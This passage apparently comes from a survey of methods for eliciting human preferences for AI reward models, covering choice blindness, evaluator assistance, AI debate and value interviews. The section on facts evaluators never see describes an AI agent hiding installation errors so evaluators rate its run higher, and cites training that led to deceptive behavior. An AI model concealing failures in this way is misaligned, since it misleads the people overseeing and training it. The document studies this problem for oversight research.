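Suppose half of the evaluators like long answers and half like short ones. Given a short, a medium and a long answer, they split evenly on every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Asking each person for the best of the three distinguishes the two cases. If each step in length changes an answer's value by 2 points, 44% choose the long answer, 44% the short one and 12% the medium one. If nobody cares about length, each answer gets a third of the choices.

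*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) makes this argument for any feature. If half of a population has certain weights and the other half has the opposite weights, the population splits evenly on every pair, whatever the weights are. The paper uses a theorem from econometrics to show that choices from sets of three can identify the whole distribution of weights, even if each person makes only one choice. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of people and scores that are weighted sums of known features. It also requires that the features vary enough in every direction and that the answers people see are unrelated to their preferences.

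Many varied comparisons by the same person can also identify that person's weights, but a modern reward model has too many features for this to be practical.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice, and the researchers used an algorithm to try to group people by personality and train a model for each group. For the two opposite personalities, the best models predicted preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy after training on choices between pairs, and 58.4% for both after training on choices among sets of three. With plenty of data and known personalities, accuracy was 76% to 77%. Three-way choices therefore removed the ambiguity in theory, but the preferences were still difficult to estimate.

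Like choices between two answers, they also reveal only the weights that people act on.

### Feedback on features and written reasons

A developer can ask evaluators directly what a preference rests on. With feature-level feedback, the evaluator says which answer is safer, which is clearer and so on. The developer trains a reward model for each feature and combines the models' scores, using weights it either chooses or learns from overall preferences. In the music data, separate judgments revealed conflicts that one overall choice would have hidden.

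Feature-level feedback can make uninformative pairs useful. In the earlier example with two equally likely hypotheses, choices between a safe, fluent answer and a dangerous, plain one did not show which feature mattered. If evaluators always correctly name the feature that decided their choice, one reply provides one bit, which is enough to identify the correct hypothesis. If they name the right feature 80% of the time, a reply provides 0.28 bits, and if the feature they name is unrelated to their choice, it provides none.

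Chidambaram and colleagues point out that ratings on several features cost more to collect, and that the developer must fix the list of features in advance. Some features are hard to anticipate, such as cultural or political influences on preferences, or drug interactions. Written reasons don't require a fixed list, because evaluators can mention anything and a language model can sort their reasons into features afterwards.

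With written reasons, a developer can train a reward model to write a critique like the evaluators' before it gives a score, or train its safety score only on choices that people explained by safety. The developer can also check the reasons themselves. If one evaluator in ten writes that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people who take warfarin, the developer can look this up and correct the label. If the developer only counted votes, the other nine evaluators would outvote her even though her reason is correct. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, notes that research on richer feedback remains fragmented, and that it is often unclear how the form of the feedback relates to the training method.

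### Reasons for choices people did not make

We can attribute a choice to its stated reason only if that reason influenced the choice. Psychologists have long doubted that it does because of experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their choice and then give reasons for choosing the option they had rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran this kind of experiment with comparisons of chatbot answers.

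Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some comparisons, the next page displayed one of the two answers, labeled it as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the answer displayed was the one they had rejected. Participants did not say anything was wrong in 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

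The 91% figure does not mean that people invented reasons 91% of the time. AI raters compared each explanation with both answers:

| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A statement that the answer was the wrong one | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of the swaps, therefore, people clearly justified an answer they had rejected. More often, they described the answer they had chosen, or wrote something like "Good response. I like it" that could apply to either. Some may also have noticed the swap without mentioning it, since nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

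The design probably made swaps easier to miss than in ordinary work. The explanation page showed only one answer and no label, and many of the pairs may have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent, specific explanation does not prove what caused a choice. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping both answers visible and asking for details that they can check. They can check whether a statement about ibuprofen is correct, for example, even if it was not the evaluator's real motive.

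Wu also reversed labels at random to see how mistaken choices affect reward models. With 10% of labels reversed, a small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But its average score difference between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed. For a larger model, the difference halved at about 33%. Mistaken choices can therefore substantially shrink the preference strengths a reward model infers while barely changing its accuracy, which is another reason to ask people about strength directly.

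None of these questions reveals an error that the evaluator has missed. Someone who does not know that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin might offer \$1 for the ibuprofen answer, say she is very confident, rank it first of three and explain that it is more thorough. Her replies would be honest and consistent, and thoroughness might be her real reason, but none of them would show how much the danger matters to her. To find that out, the developer has to make sure she knows about the interaction.

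## Giving evaluators more time, evidence and help

An evaluator who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin can find out if the developer gives her time and a reference work, or an AI system that points out possible flaws. In Xing's model, such help raises the attention multiplier. But it can also persuade her to give a particular answer, and the developer has to separate the two effects before trusting her new choice over her old one.

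### What a change in choices reveals

Suppose the developer randomly assigns evaluators to judge a pair either unaided or with help. Let $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ be the attention multipliers in the two groups, and assume that help does not change the default $\eta$. Then

$$\ell_0 = \eta + \beta_0\Delta, \qquad \ell_1 = \eta + \beta_1\Delta, \qquad \ell_1 - \ell_0 = (\beta_1 - \beta_0)\Delta.$$

The default cancels in the difference between the two groups' log odds. If help raises attention, $\beta_1 - \beta_0$ is positive and the log odds move toward the better answer, even if a strong default still leads both groups to choose the worse answer most of the time. This follows from Xing's equation, but Xing leaves experiments on time, information and AI assistance to future work.

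The size of the gap is still unknown. A change of 1 in the log odds could come from a gap of 4 and a rise in attention of 0.25, or from a gap of 1 and a rise of 1. If the developer chooses a scale on which $\beta$ never exceeds 1, attention cannot rise by more than 1, so the gap must be at least as large as the change in log odds.

Suppose 52% of unaided evaluators choose the plain answer in the warfarin pair, and in the paracetamol pair 52% choose the answer that mentions the dose earlier. The developer then lets a second group use a reference work on drug interactions.

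| Pair | Unaided | With help | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 52% | 85% | 1.65 |
| Paracetamol | 52% | 53% | 0.04 |

In the warfarin pair, the plain answer had a hidden advantage. With 200 evaluators in each group, the true change would probably lie between 1.2 and 2.1, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The paracetamol result, a move from 52% to 53%, is harder to interpret because two explanations fit it equally well. The answers may be nearly tied, with a gap of 0.12 and attention rising from 0.67 to 1, or the gap may be 4, with attention rising only from 0.02 to 0.03. The gap could be that large if, for example, one answer recommended a dose that is unsafe for people with liver disease, which a reference work on drug interactions would not reveal. A developer can therefore use this method to find a hidden difference, but can't confirm a near-tie without showing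 that the same help exposes similar flaws in pairs with known answers. A larger sample would not distinguish the two explanations, and it would take roughly 19,000 evaluators per group just to establish that the move was not chance.

### Facts that evaluators never see

An evaluator who skims past the word "ibuprofen" needs more time, but if they read it and don't recognize the danger, they need a reference work. More attention will not help in either case if the danger depends on information missing from both the prompt and all available sources.

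Lang and colleagues give a precise account of this limit. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and not the events $s$ that produced it. She forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what happened and values the log at the average return $G$ under that belief:

$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s), \qquad P(o \text{ chosen over } o') = \sigma\big(\beta(\bar G(o) - \bar G(o'))\big).$$

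In the example of the AI agent that hides error messages, suppose a failed installation is worth 0 if the user can see the error and −1 if the agent hides it, and not attempting the installation is worth 1. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent made no attempt and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the empty log looks worth 0.8. If the agent hid a failure, 69% of such evaluators will still prefer its run to the one with the visible error when $\beta = 1$, and 92% will when $\beta = 3$. Closer attention makes the choices worse because the evidence on the screen is misleading. The two-condition comparison would also give the wrong direction for the gap, because it shows only how the gap appears from the logs.

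Lang and colleagues prove that, even if the developer knows exactly what evaluators believe, choices cannot distinguish two return functions that give every observation the same average return, up to a constant. In their example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The developer can then learn only an average value for the two cases, however many choices evaluators make, and a reward model that fits every choice may still reward suppression.

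The remedy is to show evaluators the missing facts. This can be expensive, and Lang and colleagues mention the option of combining a few judgments based on full information with many based on partial information. They also cite earlier experiments, including one by Wen and colleagues in 2024, in which training on feedback from evaluators with limited time or information led to deceptive behavior.

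### Sources and research time

Access to sources can improve judgment, but the experiments so far show modest gains. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked people recruited online whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. The main test therefore used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, of which it judged only 60.5% correctly.

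Everyone could search the web. Separate groups, of about 72 people on average, also saw different parts of the AI's work.

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Two AI analyses with opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

Only the search results with quotations gave a statistically significant improvement. People with this help rated about 15 sentences an hour in a later round, compared with 25 an hour for unaided people in an earlier round, though the earlier round included easier sentences. A developer can save people's time by having them rate only the sentences on which the AI has low confidence. When Jain and colleagues did this, giving people the quotations and combining their ratings by majority vote, accuracy on the full set rose to 91.3%.

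As the same pool of people gained practice, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve overall results either.

The effects of extra research time are less clear. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. They earned \$17.50 per question, and some also received a bonus for each correct answer.

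People who saw GPT-4's answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also received a list of AI-written questions to research. Ten people who researched the original questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so the people who saw its answers would have done just as well by always accepting them.

No group had less time, so the study can't show how much the 20 minutes contributed. After people read GPT-4's answer, doing research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer. But people also became more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any one claim in GPT-4's answer as support for its conclusion.

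### Separating information from persuasion

If help changes the default from $\eta_0$ to $\eta_1$, the change in log odds becomes

$$\ell_1 - \ell_0 = (\beta_1 - \beta_0)\Delta + (\eta_1 - \eta_0),$$

and its sign no longer has to match the sign of the value gap.

This can happen even if nobody tries to persuade the evaluator. In the earlier example from Matějka and McKay's theory, she expects the fluent answer to be better in 64% of pairs. Suppose a reference work makes checking easier, reducing her information cost $\kappa$ from 6 to 4. When the plain answer is better, her chance of choosing it rises from 12% to 40%. When the fluent answer is better, her chance of choosing it falls from 97% to 92%, because she relies less on her habit of picking fluent answers. Her choices move toward the plain answer in both cases, so the change doesn't show which answer is better. Reducing $\kappa$ further,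 from 4 to 2, would show it, because her chance of choosing the better answer rises in both cases, to 77% when it is the plain one and 94% when it is the fluent one.

Persuasion is easier to test for, because the developer can control its direction. One method is to assign an AI adviser at random to argue for either answer. If the adviser adds a push $p$ toward whichever answer it defends, then

$$\ell_{\text{for }A} = \eta + \beta_1\Delta + p, \qquad \ell_{\text{for }B} = \eta + \beta_1\Delta - p.$$

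Averaging the log odds of choosing $A$ after an adviser argues for $A$ and after one argues for $B$ cancels the effect of persuasion, much as swapping positions cancels a preference for the left side. Suppose 52% of people choose $A$ unaided, 80% choose it after hearing an adviser argue for $A$, and 23% choose it after hearing an adviser argue for $B$. The average log odds are 0.09, almost the same as the unaided 0.08. The advisers persuaded people in both directions without helping them see which answer was better, though the 80% alone would have suggested a hidden difference between the answers.

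When the correct answer is known, a developer can run the same test with help that is sometimes wrong, deliberately or not. Let $c_R$ be the change in the log odds of a correct judgment when the help is right, and $c_W$ the change when it is wrong. If the help pushes evaluators toward the answer it supports equally strongly in both cases, the gain from information is $(c_R + c_W)/2$ and the push is $(c_R - c_W)/2$.

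In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, who judged claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, one AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned verdict and answered questions. People's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the assigned verdict was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong.

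In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a chatbot, spending about seven minutes on each. The table gives the results of the calculation above for both experiments and for two kinds of help from the fact-checking study.

| Help | Change when AI is right | Change when AI is wrong | Gain from information | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain) | +0.43 | +0.11 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
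| The same, plus reasoning and verdict (Jain) | +0.90 | −0.77 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| One AI adviser (Rahman) | +1.16 | −0.96 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| Conversation with a chatbot (Recchia) | +1.51 | −0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |

The quotations informed people more than they shifted them toward whatever the AI favored, while the other kinds of help mostly caused that shift. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations made the shift five times as large and removed most of the gain from information.

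These estimates are rough. Only Rahman and colleagues randomized when the AI would be wrong. In the other studies, the AI's mistakes probably fell on harder questions, where its sources may also have been worse. The chatbot figures come from people's stated probabilities, while the others come from their choices.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared people who answered quiz questions with a persuader to people who answered alone. Persuaders raised accuracy when they argued for correct answers and lowered it when they argued for incorrect ones. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a larger effect in both directions than people who were paid to persuade. A more capable adviser can therefore make evaluators less accurate if it is often wrong.

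### Debate and critiques

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The debate is meant to balance their influence on the person and have each system expose flaws the other would leave out. A single adviser has no opponent to do this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with a single adviser, many human errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

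Rahman and colleagues compared debate with advice from a single adviser, in sessions of about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. People with mainstream and skeptical views both gained about 7 points from debate. The gain from debate was 0.31 in log odds, about three times the gain from information that the single adviser provided.

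In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five formats, using questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of up to 100 words. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, the debate group started below 50%, so random guessing the second time would also have produced some improvement.

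People who rated their confidence after a debate at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A developer could keep only confident judgments, or give them more weight in a vote. Discussing the question with other people after the debate did not improve accuracy. Developers also can't assume that AI judges will respond as people do, since the same format helped GPT-5.2 but not several other models.

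Debate did not help in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the AI's preferred verdict was wrong, but it did not improve accuracy when that verdict was right. Debate gave people twice as much text to read as the next longest kind of help, and they may have ignored it. The researchers had also not trained the AI to argue both sides, and each side made its case only once.

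Recchia and colleagues gave half of the people in their chatbot experiment an argument for each answer before the conversation. These people moved less toward the chatbot's answer than the others did (1.07 compared with 1.60 in log odds) and were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' did. Seeing an argument for each answer appears to protect people from bad advice more reliably than it helps them find the right answer.

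An AI-written critique is less work for the evaluator because it only has to point out possible flaws. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), studies by Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024) found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though AI critics sometimes invented problems. For the warfarin pair, a critique that mentions bleeding gives the evaluator something specific to look up, but an invented danger could turn her against a good answer if she doesn't check it.

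### From facts to values

All the accuracy figures above depend on known answers. Jain and colleagues point out that developers may have no good source of correct labels for moral reasoning questions, and the same is true of many comparisons between chatbot responses.

The results on factual questions apply best when evaluators agree on what matters but lack a fact. If everyone judging the warfarin pair cares about the patient's health, an evaluator who learns about the interaction needs no further argument to prefer the safe answer. The experiments suggest showing her the relevant passage from a reference work without an AI verdict beside it. They do not show how heavily she will weigh the danger against, say, a clearer explanation.

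Other comparisons depend on how much weight evaluators give to competing considerations. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home, and one answer stresses her duty to him while the other stresses her own health. If an AI adviser argues for the second answer and the share of evaluators who prefer it rises from 52% to 85%, the adviser may have drawn attention to something they had neglected, or it may just have argued well. Having the adviser argue for each side in turn helps, but the developer has to assume that it argues equally well for both. On a factual task, the developer could test this assumption against known answers.

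Closer agreement among evaluators doesn't show that help improved their judgment. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a study in which four reviewers who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have revealed a weakness that deserved the same response from everyone, or it may have anchored the reviewers to a similar score. Either explanation is possible, because only four reviewers read the critique and there was no correct rating to compare theirs against.

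A developer can ask evaluators to record a judgment before they see any help. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced overreliance on AI advice. The developer can also compare the first judgments with the final ones to see which evaluators changed their minds, then ask them what new fact or argument persuaded them.

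## Interviewing people about their values

An evaluator who knows nothing about drug interactions can still say that the patient's safety should count for much more than writing style in the warfarin comparison. A pharmacist or an AI system can then work out which answer is safer. Interviews make this division of labor possible. The interviewer asks a person which criteria matter to her, and the developer builds a reward model that applies those criteria to answers she may never see.

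### Criteria from the person, facts from the model

The evaluators in the earlier example give safety a weight of 0.8 and fluency a weight of 0.2 on reflection, but when hurried they notice only a quarter of any difference in safety. If the plain answer is one unit safer and the other is one unit more fluent, they choose each equally often, although their considered weights favor the plain answer by $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If an evaluator reports her weights in an interview and the reward model detects the full difference in safety, the developer recovers the gap of 0.6, even though she would have missed the ibuprofen herself.

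This assumes that people can report their criteria and that the model interprets and applies them correctly. If the model, like the hurried evaluators, detects only a quarter of the difference in safety, it will also score the answers equally.

People also rarely give their criteria numerical weights. "Safety matters most" fits weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but it also fits 0.55 and 0.45. The value gap would be 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. An interview may therefore show which criteria matter, and in what order, without showing how large a value gap is.

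### A reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a reward model for each person from a single conversation. In their first study, people defined "respectful" behavior for a simulated farm worker. The worker moves around a small grid of four orchards, each with a different owner, and earns rewards for picking apples but none for collecting garbage. An earlier version of the paper, Blair, Larson and Law (2024), *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, describes the steps in more detail:

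1. **Varied examples.** Software sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the worker's behavior into groups and picks the most typical recording from each.
2. **Critique.** The person says whether the worker was respectful in each recording and explains why in one to three sentences.
3. **Hypotheses.** A language model suggests what she is basing her judgments on, such as whether the worker stays in its own orchard. It also lists criteria she could consider, such as whether the worker picks up garbage or takes other people's apples.
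4. **Revision.** She says which of these matter to her. If her view has changed, she can go back and judge the first recordings again.
5. **Uncertain cases.** The language model predicts her judgment of other recordings, and she judges and explains the one it is least certain about.
6. **Reward model.** The language model receives the whole conversation and a description of a new recording, then classifies the behavior as respectful or disrespectful.

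For the fifth step, Blair and colleagues measure uncertainty as $U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 55% and 45% give an uncertainty of 0.9, and 99% and 1% give 0.02. This measure finds cases where the model is unsure how to apply what the person has said. It can miss a criterion that never came up in the interview, because the model may give a wrong answer with low uncertainty.

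In the second study, people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would cause harm. After the dialogue, participants in both studies labeled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these to test the reward models and the other 30 to train simple neural networks for comparison.

| | Respectful behavior | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
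| Reward model from the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Simple network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Simple network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Participants who went back to revise | 7 | 1 |

The first study's percentages are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on respectful cases and on disrespectful ones, so guessing scores 50%. Reflection improved the reward model by 9 points in that study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13). In the second study it added 12 points, but with only nine people the interval is wide, from 4 to 27.

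Personal reward models were most useful where people disagreed. Participants judged respect by 12 criteria between them. One relied on a single criterion, three used seven each, and only one pair used the same set. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. In the car study, eight of the nine participants wanted to minimize casualties and eight cared about traffic rules, so pooling their labels worked well.

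The simple networks also beat the dialogue in the car study, by 12 to 14 points. Their input was a list of 26 numbers for each scenario, which already specified the features that might matter. The dialogue needed only six examples per person, while the networks needed 30 labels, but it did not save time. Participants spent about 18 minutes on the dialogue and 12 minutes labeling 50 scenarios, which suggests that 30 labels would take about seven. In the orchard study, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes and the dialogue took 16, but there the dialogue gave better predictions.

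It is harder to say what caused the improvement over the version without reflection. Nobody used that version. In the 2024 paper by Blair and colleagues, the researchers built it from what each participant had said before reflecting, but they collected every test label after the dialogue. Suppose a participant began by caring only about boundaries and then decided, after reading the model's suggestions, that garbage mattered too. The version without reflection would have to predict her new judgments from her old criteria. Several participants said their definitions changed in this way.

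A fairer test would randomly assign some people to skip the reflection and have everyone label scenarios before and after the conversation. It is also unclear whether the suggestions help people discover their values or steer them toward new ones. The studies also provide little evidence about the revision step, since most participants never used it and the researchers allowed only one round. The language models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so a current model might interpret people's explanations better.

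### Letting a language model write the questions

The adaptive methods for choosing comparisons select from a pool of existing pairs. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model writes each question based on the person's earlier replies. The model can invent an example for her to judge, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open question, such as what her hobbies are and why she enjoys them. It then uses the transcript to predict her judgments on new cases.

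Li and colleagues tested this on 388 people, who spent up to five minutes describing their preferences. Each participant then judged whether they would like to read each of 16 articles, whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 email addresses was valid. The researchers scored each method by the probability the model assigned to the participant's actual answers, giving more credit when that probability rose early in the five minutes. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward.

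In the article and email tasks, asking open-ended questions predicted people's answers significantly better than having them write a paragraph. On the moral question, the two methods did about equally well. Each combination of method and task had only 20 to 30 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

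The moral task is the closest of the three to learning deliberative values, so the lack of a clear advantage there is disappointing. The email task mostly measures what people believe about a technical standard, but it also shows how a stated rule can fail. The preprint of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A model that followed this rule literally would have wrongly rejected the ".edu" address.

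### Choosing which criteria to ask about

An interviewer who can ask only a few questions has to decide which criteria to raise. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask what to take for a headache. One is a marathon runner who wants fast relief before a race, and ibuprofen suits him. The other is a pregnant woman who should avoid ibuprofen but may not know that. Twenty to thirty preferences might be relevant, including how much clinical detail a person wants and whether they need reassurance, but each user in the paper's data cares about only two to four.

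Their method, Pep, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then questions a new user in a loop, much as active learning chooses pairs, each time asking about the preference whose answer should reveal the most about her whole profile.

Suppose there are two equally common types of user. Among the first type, 90% want details about medication safety and 80% want reassurance. Among the second, 20% want details and 30% want reassurance. Before any questions, a user has a 55% chance of wanting reassurance. If she says she wants details, the probability that she belongs to the first type rises from 50% to 82%, and the probability that she wants reassurance rises to 71%, although nobody has asked her about reassurance.

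Bose and colleagues tested Pep on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions. They scored the final answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. After five questions, Pep averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a much larger language model trained with reinforcement learning to choose its questions. On the mathematical problems, that model asked every user the same questions regardless of their replies.

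However, assuming that each user has average preferences scores about 75.5 without asking any questions, so most of the improvement over a generic answer comes from knowing what people usually want. Choosing questions adaptively closed 24% of the remaining gap, and choosing them at random closed 21%. Without the learned correlations, further questions improved the answers very slowly. Drawing good inferences from each reply mattered more than finding the ideal question.

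Language models played all the users in this experiment. That is a serious limitation for learning about values, because Li and colleagues found in 2023 that simulated people were poor substitutes for real ones on the moral question. Pep also works from a fixed list of preferences, and Bose and colleagues note that it does not help people form preferences they have not yet considered. A profile of preferences can also leave out facts the assistant needs to answer safely. An interviewer who asks the pregnant woman only how much detail she wants could profile her preferences accurately and still recommend ibuprofen, because the interviewer would not know she is pregnant.

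### Value statements and the moral graph

In an earlier project, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to combine many people's values into one guide for AI behavior. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* defines a value as a set of criteria that someone attends to when making a choice, and that matter to her beyond getting the task done. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value in this sense.

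The researchers recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If the participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good it was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by that value, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. GPT-4 summarized the result as a "values card", which the participant could edit. One criterion for the abortion question was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. Ninety-seven percent of participants completed a card.

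To compare the values, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small cycle. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A value ranks higher when it improves on other highly ranked values.

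Most participants felt well represented (89.1%) and thought their own value had a fair place in the graph (89%). They were about as likely to endorse a value that came from a different question (38.3%) as one that came from their own question (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it is fairly weak evidence. Software had selected the values shown for their similarity to the participant's own, and a vague value would seem to fit every situation.

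The votes about wisdom are also comparison labels, and the stories could create a default. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A developer could measure this influence as it would an AI adviser's, by showing other participants a story that favors the opposite change. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study did not test whether the values would improve a chatbot's answers.

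### Interviews with thousands of people

AI interviewers have since reached far more people. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of its model Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week of December 2025. Everyone answered the same main questions, and Claude adapted its follow-ups to their replies. Anthropic had first tried this interviewer on 1,250 professionals. According to Anthropic's description of the tool, researchers set a study's goals and questions, and Claude drafts an interview guide from them.

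The follow-ups changed what people said they wanted. Many began by talking about productivity. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some who wanted to automate their email said they hoped to spend more time with their families. An AI system given only their first answer might help them take on more work.

Claude then assigned each person's hopes to a single main category, such as "professional excellence" (18.8%) or "time freedom" (11.1%). The percentages therefore depend on how Claude classified people who wanted both. Participants were all Claude users, and they described their hopes before their concerns, which may have made the interviews more positive. Their responses are much too general to determine which of two medical answers is better.

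Longer interviews do not necessarily produce more accurate criteria. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) found that spoken replies in 252 AI-run interviews contained 236% more words than typed ones but only 28% more themes. More than half of the participants still preferred to type, for comfort and privacy. *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (The Irish Times, 2026) raises the possibility that people give a chatbot different answers.

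There is better evidence that people sometimes accept a wrong interpretation of their views when an interviewer asks them to confirm it. Sepulvado (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, ran an experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked for more detail and sorted replies into categories during the survey. The replies became more informative, but some respondents agreed with categories that did not fit, which slightly increased the number of errors. People could also agree too readily when a language model proposes a criterion for respect and asks whether it is right. An interviewer can reduce this risk by asking the person to choose between two interpretations, or to judge a case where the two lead to different answers.

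### Predicting choices or winning agreement

Blair et al. and Li et al. judge an interview by how well it predicts a person's later choices. This demanding test allows a direct comparison with methods that use only labels, but the person's inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. If she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, no model can reliably predict more than 80% of her answers. Repeating some test scenarios would show how much of a reward model's error comes from this inconsistency.

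The larger problem is that the test rewards a model for reproducing people's mistakes. Suppose an evaluator says that safety matters most, then judges ten pairs of medical answers and overlooks a dangerous drug combination in three of them. A reward model that applies her criterion correctly will agree with her on only seven pairs, while one that imitates her hurried choices could agree on all ten.

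Klingefjord and colleagues instead asked people whether the result expressed what they cared about. This lets people reject a criterion that predicts their choices but that they don't endorse, such as a preference for longer answers. But people agree easily. Almost everyone would accept "be honest and helpful" as a value, and it would not settle many comparisons. People in the choice-blindness experiments also sometimes defended choices they never made. A developer could check how much agreement means by showing some participants another person's values card. If 89% endorse their own card and 80% endorse a stranger's, the 89% is weak evidence that the interview captured anything personal.

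Cases where a person's choice conflicts with her stated criterion are the most informative. The developer can show her the conflict, along with any relevant facts, and ask which she would change. The participant who accepted the ".edu" address would probably change the rule. An evaluator who said that safety matters most but chose the ibuprofen answer would probably change her choice once she learned about the interaction. Some people will revise a rule just to fit the current case, so the developer should then test the new rule on cases they have not seen.

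## Whether deliberation reveals values or creates them

The methods so far assume that a person with the facts and enough time will reach a settled evaluation, which a developer can then try to recover. This is plausible for the warfarin pair, because almost anyone who learns about the bleeding wants to prevent it. It is more doubtful for the woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home. She might reach a firm view after a long conversation, even though another, equally fair one would have left her just as sure of the opposite. The conversation would then have partly created the value the developer wanted to measure.

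### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

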